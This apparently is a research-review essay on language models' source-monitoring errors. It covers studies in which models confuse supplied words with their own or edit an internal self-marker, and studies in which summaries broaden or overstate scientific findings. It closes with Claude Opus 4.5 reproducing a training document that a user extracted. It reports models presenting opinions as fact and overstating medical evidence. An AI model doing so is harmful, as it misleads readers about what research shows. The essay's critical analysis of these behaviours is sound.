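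### Judging a word at once

The test used pairs of related words from 36 DRM lists. For half of the pairs, the user's message contained both words and the model had to copy the second. For the other half, the second word was blank and the model had to generate one. The model also rated how closely the two words were related, labeled the second word "external" (supplied by the user) or "internal" (its own), and gave a confidence rating from 1 to 6.

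All six models have downloadable weights. Four are Google's Gemma 3 at two sizes, 12 and 27 billion parameters, with a standard version and a "QAT" version of each. The QAT versions are trained to run on less precise numbers. The other two are Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4, a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token.

In the first experiment, the models judged each word either in the reply where they produced it or two turns later. Every model identified all of its own words correctly in both formats. The task was easy because the message with the blank was still directly above the question.

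Llama 3.3 70B identified 94.4% of the supplied words when it did everything in one reply and 100% when the steps were spread over several turns. Gemma 3 12B identified only 47.9% over several turns, which is about chance.

The main cause of these errors was misreading. Models sometimes gave a different word from the one they had been asked to copy, and they were then much more likely to get its origin wrong. Gemma 3 12B gave a different word for 63.2% of supplied words when it answered in one reply. When the models copied the word correctly, their predicted accuracy in identifying its origin was at least 90.9%, excluding one model whose estimate was unreliable.

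Misread words are hard to score. If the user supplies "pillow" and the model writes "blanket", "internal" is wrong for the user's word but arguably right for the model's. The published percentages imply that Gemma 3 12B labelled all 15 of its misread words as internal in the several-turn format. But it also labelled only 53.5% of the correctly copied words as external in that format, so misreading does not explain all of its errors.

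### Judging a word after a delay

In the second experiment, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half of each kind. It then saw the first word of each pair and had to say whether the second had been external or internal. Ranjan and colleagues ran each model 200 times in each condition, which gave 72,000 judgments in total.

Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76.3% of supplied words but only 38.5% of their own. Ranjan and colleagues call this an advantage for external items, but it mostly reflects a preference for answering "external". The models also gave that answer for 61.5% of their own words, which brings the rate to about 69% of all words. Guessing "external" at random at that rate would be right for 69% of supplied words and 31% of the models' own, only about seven percentage points below the models' actual scores.

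The same weakness shows up in d′, the measure of sensitivity used for the fan test. If "internal" counts as a yes, the hit rate is 0.385 and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.763 = 0.237:

d′ = z(0.385) − z(0.237) = −0.293 − (−0.717) = 0.42

The bias, calculated as in the fan test, is 0.51, which is a lean towards "the user said it".

These pooled figures combine models that performed very differently. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated d′ for each run, and the average was close to zero for most models, but for Llama 3.3 70B it was 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. If five models scored 50% and the sixth had a d′ of 2 with no bias, which corresponds to 84% correct, the average would be about 56%. The actual average was 57.4%, so one model may account for most of the accuracy above 50%.

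Misreading was no longer the main problem. The models attributed only 79.1% of supplied words to the right source even when they had copied them correctly, compared with 67.9% when they had misread them.

### Was it a test of memory?

Ranjan and colleagues conclude that source monitoring gets worse under memory load, but as in the word-list tests, the earlier text was still in the context window, so a model could in principle check whether the user's message had contained a word or a blank. Without feedback, doubling the number of pairs also made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the amount of material wasn't the main difficulty.

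The wording of the question may have contributed. The only word shown was the first word of the pair, which the user had always supplied. A model that interpreted the question as being about that word would answer "external" every time. The QAT version of Gemma 3 27B came close to this. Without feedback, it got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. Ranjan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

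The earliest pairs may also have no longer been in some models' context. The researchers left the maximum context length at their software's default, and a conversation that exceeded it would have lost some of its text. This is most likely in the feedback conditions, where every message was longer.

### What feedback changed

In half of the runs, each new message began with a note on whether the model's previous response was correct. During the test, the note also gave the right answer for the previous word. The table shows the average accuracy in both conditions, with d′ and bias calculated from those averages.

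| | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | Average | d′ | Bias towards "external" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Feedback removed the bias but didn't make the models better overall at telling their own words from supplied ones. They improved on their own words by about as much as they got worse on supplied words, where feedback multiplied the odds of misattributing a word by 3.7. We would expect this if most models learned only that "internal" was often the right answer.

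Individual models reacted very differently. With 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 70B improved from a d′ of 2.01 to 2.28. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, meaning it tended to call its own words external and the user's internal. With no bias, a d′ of −0.95 corresponds to about 32% correct, so reversing every answer would give about 68%. The model evidently used some information about where the words came from, but in the wrong direction. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that it may have overreacted to being told it was wrong, though they did not look inside the model to check.

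### Confidence

When the models judged words immediately, they were more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones. After the delay, average confidence in correct and incorrect answers differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale. The models rated their confidence in correct answers 0.06 points higher than in incorrect ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it.

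Confidence depended much more on which model was answering. The QAT version of Gemma 3 27B, which often got all its own words wrong, had about 18 times Gemma 3 12B's odds of giving a higher confidence rating. Llama 4 never gave the top rating in 12,000 judgments.

Llama 3.3 70B became more accurate with feedback, but its confidence became misleading. When one correct and one incorrect answer were compared at random, the correct one had the higher confidence only about 34% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Among supplied words alone, however, confidence tracked accuracy better with feedback than without. The overall figure was low because the model's confidence also differed between supplied words and its own.

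### How people do on similar word pairs

People also tend to credit their own words to someone else. In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) gave 45 people familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word for them to supply. Participants said each pair aloud or silently. Later they saw or heard the first word and had to say whether they had perceived the second word, had imagined it, or the pair was new. They more often mistook an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse.

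One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of coming up with a word. If they don't remember any, they assume the word came from outside, which psychologists call the "it had to be you" effect. Another explanation is that people need only a little sensory detail in a memory to take it as real.

The models' bias towards answering "external" is in the same direction as people's, and Ranjan and colleagues think it fits the source monitoring framework, in which perceived items carry more sensory detail than imagined ones. The resemblance is limited because most of the models could barely tell the sources apart, whereas Ranjan and colleagues report that people in studies of this kind perform well above chance. Text in a context window also has no sound or typeface that could make a supplied word more vivid than one the model generated.

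Models resemble people more closely in their confidence. In an earlier human study with the same word lists, people were as confident in their wrong answers about imagined words as in their right ones. But people seem to benefit more from feedback than models do. Ranjan and Odegaard (2024), in *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, found that feedback on accuracy helped people identify imagined items and judge how reliable those memories were, compared with feedback on speed.

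How closely the words in a pair were related also affected people and models differently. A closely related word comes to mind so easily that people may later think they read it. In the models, relatedness made almost no difference to judgments of where a word came from, and it slightly reduced misreading in the first experiment.

The model study is relevant only to the fourth of the five predictions, about confusing similar sources. It tests that prediction only partly, because it shows confusion between two sources without varying how similar they are. Garrison and colleagues varied the similarity in a study of people. Participants were worse at recognising their own words as imagined when the other words were spoken rather than written, probably because inner speech resembles real speech.

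The study did not test the other four predictions. It had no lures, so it can't show whether a model accepts false items that fit the meaning or leans towards a theme. It didn't measure memory for wording and meaning separately, so it can't show which fades first. It also didn't present the full pair again after the delay, which would have been a simple way to test whether restoring the wording corrects the error.

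### An internal marker for the model's own messages

None of the six models was a frontier model even when the study appeared in July 2026. A newer paper, *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested a wider range of open models, 25 in all. Each model was shown the same text in a message labelled as the model's, the user's or the system's, and asked who wrote it. Only seven models recognised the messages labelled as their own. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for those messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

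Li and colleagues also found that, in 13 models, the internal activity for a message labelled as the model's own was distinct from the activity for the other two. Seven of these models recognised their own messages, while the other six showed this difference in activity but didn't use it to answer the question. This resembles the N-back results, where models contained information about a letter's position that they failed to use.

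The researchers then edited the marker in six of the seven models. When they replaced it with the marker for a user's message, the models stopped identifying their own messages as theirs. When they did the reverse, the models became more likely to identify the user's messages as their own, though the effect was small in some cases. The edits did not affect the models' answers to simple questions about the content.

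People have to infer where a memory came from, but a chat model receives a label with every message showing who wrote it, so it can fail by not using that label. In Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test, however, the label alone wasn't enough. The models had copied the supplied words into their replies, so those words and the models' own words both appeared in messages labelled as the model's. To tell them apart, the models also had to check the user's message.

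The two studies' findings on model size also conflict. Llama 4 was the largest of Ranjan and colleagues' models but did no better than some smaller ones, so they suggest that performance depends on how much of a model is active at once. One model of this type is weak evidence for that. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between self-recognition and the number of active parameters (0.09), but a moderate one with total parameters (0.42).

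Models can also attribute another source's content to themselves. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) connected two copies of a model so that one could read the other's attention cache directly. In one arrangement, the receiving copy reported its partner's private priority as its own in about half of its answers.

### People who worked with a chatbot

People can make this opposite error too, as Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) showed in *The AI Memory Gap*. They asked 184 people to come up with 40 short ideas for solving problems and to write a sentence about each. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, the participants saw the sentences again and said whether each idea and each sentence was their own or made with AI.

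When participants had come up with the idea and written the sentence themselves, they identified the source of the idea correctly 92.4% of the time. When the chatbot had supplied the idea but they had written the sentence, they were right only 37.7% of the time and usually claimed the idea as their own. They were still fairly confident in these answers, averaging 80 out of 100, and were slightly more confident when they were wrong. When the chatbot had helped with both the idea and the sentence, they were right 79.3% of the time.

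During the test, the participants saw only the sentences, not the original ideas. Many said they had used writing style to decide where something came from. A sentence in their own style would have been a misleading clue if the idea behind it had come from the chatbot.

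## Summaries of research papers that claim more than the papers do

A language model can make a research paper's findings sound broader than the authors did, even when the text it is summarising is still in its context window. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models broadened the findings, although much of what the study counted as broadening was a change of tense.

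### Three kinds of broadening

The study used 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts, and some of them also wrote 600 summaries of full medical articles. Two researchers then coded each text as "generalised" if its results included at least one of three kinds of statement:

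- A generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%". An example is "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the present tense. "The drug reduced pain" describes the patients in a trial, while "the drug reduces pain" seems to apply to patients now.
- A recommendation, such as "doctors should offer the drug", where the authors only reported what happened.

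A summary overgeneralised if it contained such a statement and the original did not. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the first two.

One abstract described a procedure that sends arterial blood through the deep veins, for patients who might lose a limb and had no conventional way to restore its blood flow. According to the abstract, the procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully". In DeepSeek's summary, it "is a safe and effective treatment option" with significant benefits for limb salvage. DeepSeek kept the right group of patients but changed a conclusion about whether the procedure could be carried out into one about how well it works.

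### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

Peters and Chin-Yee report most of their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o received a simple request to summarise them, 65 of its 100 summaries did:

- Odds for the abstracts: 20 / 80 = 0.25
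- Odds for the summaries: 65 / 35 = 1.86
- Odds ratio: 1.86 / 0.25 = 7.4

Generalised conclusions were 3.25 times as common in the summaries as in the abstracts (65% against 20%), although the odds ratio is 7.4. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates when an event is rare, but the difference grows as the event becomes more common. After adjusting for prompts and other conditions, Peters and Chin-Yee put the odds ratio at 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for LLaMA 3.3 70B. They describe these figures as how many times more likely a generalised conclusion was, but even LLaMA's highest rate, 93%, is less than five times the rate in the abstracts.

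*NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of medical articles by specialists, and these were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain generalised conclusions. Language models' summaries of the same 100 articles were significantly more likely than the articles to contain them, and the odds were 4.85 times those for the experts' summaries. The ratio of frequencies is smaller than the ratio of odds. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, 83% of the models' summaries would have, or about 1.7 times as many.

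The odds ratio of 4.85 combines results from very different models, ranging from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models, although that family did best on the abstracts. Journal Watch's writers are specialists writing for other specialists. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might compare less well with the models.

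### Model family, instructions and temperature

The table shows how many of the summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. In one condition, the prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Source | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
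| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Newer models generally broadened findings more than older ones, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the main exception. Peters and Chin-Yee report no tendency to overgeneralise in Claude models, because the models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That is too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate of 40% is twice that of the abstracts and almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%, which did differ significantly from the abstracts.

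Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more common in every model Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly doubled the odds of one overall (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). They compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they have not tested the idea. A simpler possibility is that the instruction didn't define inaccuracy, and a model may treat "the drug reduces pain" as an accurate report of a trial in which it did. Asking models to work step by step made no significant difference overall, though it raised DeepSeek's rate of generalised conclusions from 46% to 68%.

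The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperature 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore recommend a setting of 0 for important summaries, but later work on a related error suggests the opposite.

### Is a change of tense an error?

Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original text as the standard and did not judge whether a broader claim was justified. They acknowledge that generics and the present tense are often appropriate, for instance when readers want to know what a result means for them. One of their examples of overgeneralisation comes from a study of weight-loss surgery. The study reported that the surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated", which would mislead few readers.

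The total is largely a count of changes like this, from past to present tense. In the paper's breakdown by type, which covers the four oldest models, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense, for every model and prompt. New recommendations appeared in at most 5% of summaries. Generics were common, but they are in the present tense by definition, so they overlap with the changes of tense.

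The results also differ sharply between the two groups of journals. Generalised conclusions appeared in 108 of the 200 abstracts but only 20 of the 100 medical ones, so they must have appeared in 88 of the other 100. With the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries contained them for 50 of the medical abstracts, up from 20, and for 91 of the others, up from 88. For those other abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's count stayed at 88 and LLaMA 2's fell to 83. There was little room to rise above 88, but the pattern suggests that the models were rewriting the past-tense style of medical journals into the style that most other scientific abstracts already use.

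A change of style can still alter what readers believe. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, each written as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". People and models used a five-point scale to rate how widely each conclusion applied. Overall, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions 0.30 points lower.

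The effect is real but modest. Non-specialists also read past-tense claims much more broadly than psychologists and medical researchers did, so keeping the past tense would not reliably stop them from overgeneralising. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many summaries would mislead someone. The summary of the vein procedure clearly misstates the study's scope, while the one about weight-loss surgery does so slightly at most.

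### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all ten models. The closest work on 2026 models measures how certain a text sounds, rather than its tense or use of generics. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues asked models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence scientific findings or rewrite them as if for *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged which version expressed more certainty. Its judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical person's were, although people agreed only weakly with one another.

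Even when paraphrasing, the five main models changed the expressed certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the findings. Three of them raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. One of those two, Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest rate in Peters and Chin-Yee's table, so a model can evidently turn findings into present-tense generalisations without making them sound more certain on average.

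The larger models differed in whether they more often raised or lowered the certainty of findings when rewriting them as news. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty of 49.9% of findings and lowered it for 19.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it for 31.7% and lowered it for 24.0%, so Claude's advantage in the earlier study did not fully carry over. GPT-5.4 raised it for only 15.1% and lowered it for 31.0%.

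The results were more one-sided for whole abstracts. All five main models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it, though Belem and colleagues have not fully validated their method for longer texts.

They also found that temperature 0 increased distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty. The two studies measured different things in different models, so neither refutes the other, but together they cast doubt on temperature 0 as a remedy. Instructions worked better here than in the earlier study. Telling the models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty reduced distortion from 64.3% to 41.9% in the news task. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases in certainty roughly equal. About 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty, so the instruction mostly corrected the direction of the errors.

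The newest GPT models can make the opposite error and understate claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT's release and asked them to revise each one to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%. In paragraphs that analysed results, it added 1.30 qualifications with no basis in the paragraph per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro added almost none.

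Understating what a paper shows is also a scope error. One paper used readability scores to confirm that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplified the research more than other summaries did. GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification", which would make a reader think the paper had shown less than it had.

Many of the changes were reasonable, however. Two PhD students checked a sample against the full papers. The sample came from rewrites made with a prompt that asked the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The students agreed that 18 of GPT-6 Astra's changes were retractions, and both thought 13 of those were warranted and one was unnecessary. Of 60 added qualifications, both considered 36 redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong.

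Whether models added unsupported qualifications depended on the request. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, no model added any. When they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph without mentioning reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many as when they mentioned peer review. A request for accuracy made most models' claims broader in 2025, but a similar request made them narrower in 2026. This may not be a change over time, because revising a paragraph is a different task from summarising an abstract, but it is evidence against a fixed tendency to broaden claims.

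*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 still frequently overstated the strength of medical evidence. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, it answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though its response mentioned that no randomised trials existed.

### Opinions that become facts

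Summaries can also state a claim too firmly by leaving out who made it. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested for this kind of error with 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, the sort of collection a journalist might have. They asked five questions of ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from documents the user uploads.

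Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often, they presented opinions as fact, such as a senator's view of TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, or the worries of someone in a news article. They also described documents in ways the text didn't support, for example as written for a general audience.

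The sample was small and covered one topic, and only one person annotated it, so the rates are only rough. The type of error is still relevant because it looks like a human failure of source monitoring. But Gemini had the full documents in its context window, including the speakers' names. ChatGPT and NotebookLM retrieved passages, which might sometimes have left out the speaker, yet all three tools made the same kinds of mistake.

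News summaries provide more evidence that models mishandle text they are given. For *HALOGEN* (2025), Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues examined by hand 100 unsupported statements from the better-performing models' summaries of news articles. They attributed 83 to models processing the article incorrectly and 17 to models adding outside facts. One small model, OLMo 7B, produced 11 of those 17.

The 83% is a share of the errors, not an error rate. Only 2% to 3% of the individual facts in summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were unsupported. Common errors included wrong names and wrong descriptions of what happened, and the study did not count broadened claims separately. When the models simplified texts instead of summarising them, about half of the errors involved inserted information, so the mix of errors depends on the task. All of these models are now old.

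### Why lost wording is a poor explanation

A model summarising an abstract still has the original wording in its context window, including the dose, the patient group and the past tense. In the word-list experiments, having the list available was enough for most models to reject lures. If lost wording caused the broad summaries, having the abstract available should have prevented them too.

The model could still have the text available but fail to use it well, as happened with letter positions in the N-back experiments. GPT-5's answer about shoulder surgery is a clear example, since the response included the limitation but the limitation did not change its conclusion.

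Researchers could test directly whether a model has lost information about a study by asking it, after it has written a broad summary, which patients the study covered and how long it lasted. Correct answers would rule out such a loss. Peters and Chin-Yee did not ask these questions.

Broad summaries fit only one of the five predictions about gist-based errors, that errors lean towards the theme, and any preference for typical-sounding statements would also produce that pattern. Belem and colleagues tested a related idea, that models become more certain about claims they already treat as true. They found no meaningful correlation between a model's prior support for a claim and how much the certainty changed when the model rewrote it.

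The human comparison is not really about memory either. Journal Watch's writers presumably had the articles in front of them, as did the scientists who wrote the 88 generalised abstracts. When people write broad conclusions with the evidence at hand, psychologists would suspect habits and incentives before faulty memory.

### Length, style and reward

A summary has to leave something out, and qualifications are easy to cut, which explains some overclaims well. One trial found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 shortened this to the claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, dropping the doses, the placebo and the time limit.

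Compression can't explain why "was" became "is", because the change saves almost no space. It also doesn't explain why the Journal Watch summaries stayed close to the articles. Belem and colleagues found distortion in paraphrases of single sentences, where the models didn't need to cut anything, and differences in length did not fully account for the distortion.

A style learned in training fits more of the evidence. Models train on large amounts of scientific and popular writing, much of which states findings as general truths. That would explain why they brought medical abstracts closer to other scientific abstracts, and why most of the models Belem and colleagues tested distorted certainty more when imitating a newspaper. Some models adopted phrases typical of science journalism and replaced cautious verbs with stronger ones such as "discovered".

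Models do more than copy an average human style, however. The five main models changed the certainty of findings in 44% to 75% of cases, compared with 23.9% for journalists' reports on the same findings. The comparison is rough because the journalists may have had other information and goals.

Models may also be affecting how the papers they summarise are written. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. The timing suggests a link but doesn't show that models removed the hedges.

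Abstracts can introduce overstatement too. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when reading the abstract than when reading the discussion. A summary that is faithful to an abstract could still overstate the paper. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of abstracts with the abstracts themselves, so this can't explain the broadening they found in those summaries.

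The other leading explanation is that developers adjust models after the initial training using people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer clear and confident answers, models will learn to drop qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee favour this explanation, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering in which a preference for expressions of certainty emerged after such training. ChatGPT-5's answers about how best to report a finding also fit. It chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people, and its explanation was that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek-V3.1 usually chose "this study suggests", as people did, even though it rated generics as more widely applicable than ChatGPT-5 did.

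To separate the effect of reward from that of learned style, researchers would need to compare summaries by the same model before and after this training, which none of these studies did. Reward could push models towards caution as easily as confidence. Liao and colleagues had two AI reviewers score the rewritten paragraphs. Removing only the unsupported qualifications lowered the overall score by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, though part of the drop may reflect other content lost in the cuts. Four human readers compared GPT-6 Astra's heavily qualified paragraphs with those it had only polished, and found the qualified versions harder to read. Training a model on the AI reviewers' scores would therefore encourage the extra qualifications that training on those readers' ratings would discourage.

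## Claude Opus 4.5's recall of a document it was trained on

A model that reports a text from its weights can't reread it, as it could when summarising an abstract. Outsiders can rarely check such reports, because developers don't usually reveal which documents they trained a model on. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, is a partial exception because it reproduced a long internal document about its values, and Anthropic later published a revised version.

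### How the document came to light

Soon after Claude Opus 4.5's release, Richard Weiss obtained from it a text of about 14,000 tokens that the model called the "Soul overview". The text explained why Anthropic builds a technology it considers dangerous, what values Claude should have, and how Claude should treat suspicious instructions from automated systems. Language models often make up such text, so Weiss first had to consider whether the model had invented it. But *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that when he had the model repeat one response ten times, the only difference was a dropped parenthesis.

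In comments on his findings, Weiss compared his text with one that another user had obtained in a different context, and some sections matched exactly. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s Soul* describes similar matches among Reddit users. Repeated outputs stopped agreeing past the end of the document. When Weiss asked about the ending, the model identified the last section, correctly as far as he could tell, and did not make up another.

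Weiss acknowledged that he could not rule out a "consistent hallucination". Consistency shows that a model has learned a particular sequence of words, but the sequence could still be wrong.

In early December, Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the text was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it", including in supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce example text. She wrote that the extractions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful to the underlying document", without saying which parts were wrong.

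On 21 January 2026, Anthropic published the constitution, with Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, noted that it has over 35,000 tokens. Two Anthropic employees shared the company's announcement, also titled *Claude’s new constitution*, on a forum. In the post and the discussion below it, Anthropic staff said that the new text was more than twice as long as the old one and kept almost all of its content, with some copyediting. They also confirmed that Opus 4.5 had learned an earlier version.

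The model produced 14,000 tokens. If the new text is more than twice as long as the old one, the old one had at most about 17,500 tokens, so these lengths are consistent with fairly complete recall.

### What matches the published text

Willison quotes two passages from near the start of the recalled text that closely match passages in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The longest verbatim match is 32 words arguing that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused companies should be at the frontier. It includes a cross-reference, "(see our core views)", that adds nothing to the argument.

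About 73% of the recalled words across the two passages (124 of 169) belong to runs of three or more words that also appear in the published text in the same order. The table shows the main differences.

| Recalled by Opus 4.5 | Published in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| "to develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
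| "yet presses forward anyway" | "yet we are developing this very technology ourselves" |
| "This isn't cognitive dissonance" | "We don't think this is a contradiction" |
| "explicitly or subtly wrong values" | "overtly or subtly harmful values" |
| "lacks the skills" | "lack the wisdom" |
| "good values, comprehensive knowledge, and wisdom" | "values, knowledge, and wisdom" |

The model produced its text almost two months before Anthropic published the constitution, so a long exact match between the two must come from the version used in training. A difference could be the model's mistake or an edit that Anthropic made later. The 73% therefore probably underestimates how much of these passages the model recalled exactly.

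Most of the differences look like paraphrases, as we would expect if the model remembered the gist and reconstructed the wording. But an editor who wanted a plainer text would make the same kind of change. One recalled sentence switches from singular ("a model that has") to plural ("limited knowledge of themselves"), while the published version uses the plural throughout. Either the model introduced the mistake or Anthropic's editors corrected it.

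Agreement between outputs helps a little in telling memorized wording from wording rebuilt from gist. A person who rebuilds a text from its gist usually words it differently each time, so wording that recurs across users and contexts was probably memorized. Weiss found that the outputs differed mainly in the opening sentence, which gives Anthropic's mission. The words after "develop" varied a lot, usually without affecting the rest of the paragraph. Perhaps the model had learned several statements of the mission from different texts, and these interfered with one another.

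The headings are harder to compare. The published document has a preface followed by a section called "Overview", while the model's version has "Soul overview". Askell said "soul doc" was a nickname used inside Anthropic, "which Claude clearly picked up on". The model may have learned the nickname from other training material and attached it to the document, which would be a small source-monitoring error. Alternatively, the training version may have had the heading "Soul overview".

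### Two disputed additions

Forum commenters have argued that the model added things the document never contained. Their main example concerns operators, the businesses that build products on Claude and can change some of its default behaviour. The first example of such a change in the recalled text was enabling erotic content. In the published text, the example is an operator asking for depictions of violence in fiction.

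The commenters reason that Anthropic's terms of service prohibit sexually explicit content, so the company is unlikely to have used it as an example of something operators may allow. If they are right, the model replaced one kind of sensitive content with another in an otherwise accurate rule, much as a person accepts a lure in a word-list test.

The second claim is about money. Commenters noticed that the recalled text kept mentioning "revenue", and one reported that the published constitution does not. If the model added these mentions, it overstated how much the document says about revenue, which is a scope error. That commenter suggested that the model had drifted towards a familiar science-fiction story in which an AI earns money for a company.

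However, both claims compare the recalled text with a later version. Askell said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document, and Anthropic staff said that the constitution kept *almost* all of the earlier content. A company might well remove an example about erotic content before publication. Early drafts can also conflict with company policy, and even the published version says that it may be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases".

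The claim about revenue is weaker still, because the published text also discusses money. It describes Claude as central to Anthropic's "commercial success", and calls that success central to the company's mission. An editor could have replaced "revenue" with that phrase throughout. Weiss thought the financial references made sense as a way to explain to the model that Anthropic is a business that needs income.

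One commenter reported that Opus 4.5 refuses to write explicit erotic content unless the operator's instructions authorise it. This behaviour matches the recalled rule but doesn't show where the rule came from. The model could have learned it from the document, or later training could have changed both its behaviour and its recall.

A third possibility is that the model recalled real text but misattributed it to the main document. Askell and colleagues explain that Anthropic also has more specific guidelines, some of which it uses mainly in training and does not publish widely. The model may have learned the example from one of these.

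The original document would settle most of this, but Anthropic does not appear to have released it. In its announcement, the company promised further materials and an up-to-date constitution but did not mention the version used for Opus 4.5. A group called Anima keeps a public archive of the constitution's revisions, but it can only include what Anthropic publishes.

According to a commenter, the recalled text sometimes repeats a passage word for word before continuing. This is recognizable as an error even without the original, because the real document is very unlikely to contain such a repeat. Such repetition is a familiar fault in text generation and has little to do with gist.

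### Could later training have changed the memory?

The commenter who raised the erotic example thinks that reinforcement learning altered the model's memory of the document. This kind of training scores a model's responses and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed. If a response uses the weights that store the document, the adjustment can change those weights.

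The score depends on the response, not on whether the model still remembers the document correctly, so a false version of a rule could survive, or even spread, if it led to better scores. The commenter believes this happened with erotic content, perhaps because allowing it made the rules about operators more consistent.

The mechanism is plausible, but no direct evidence shows that it caused this error. The commenter argues that the change must have helped in training whether or not erotic content ever came up. An explanation this flexible could account for almost any mistake. Anthropic also uses the constitution at several stages of training, so later exposure to the text could correct earlier errors.

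If, as proposed, reinforcement learning rewrites whatever the model relies on, the model's recall of the rules about operators should have changed more than its recall of the paragraph about Anthropic's place in the industry, because the rules affect many responses and the paragraph affects few. The exact 32-word match comes from that paragraph, so it doesn't count against the proposal. Anthropic could test the prediction by comparing the original document with the model's recall before and after reinforcement learning.

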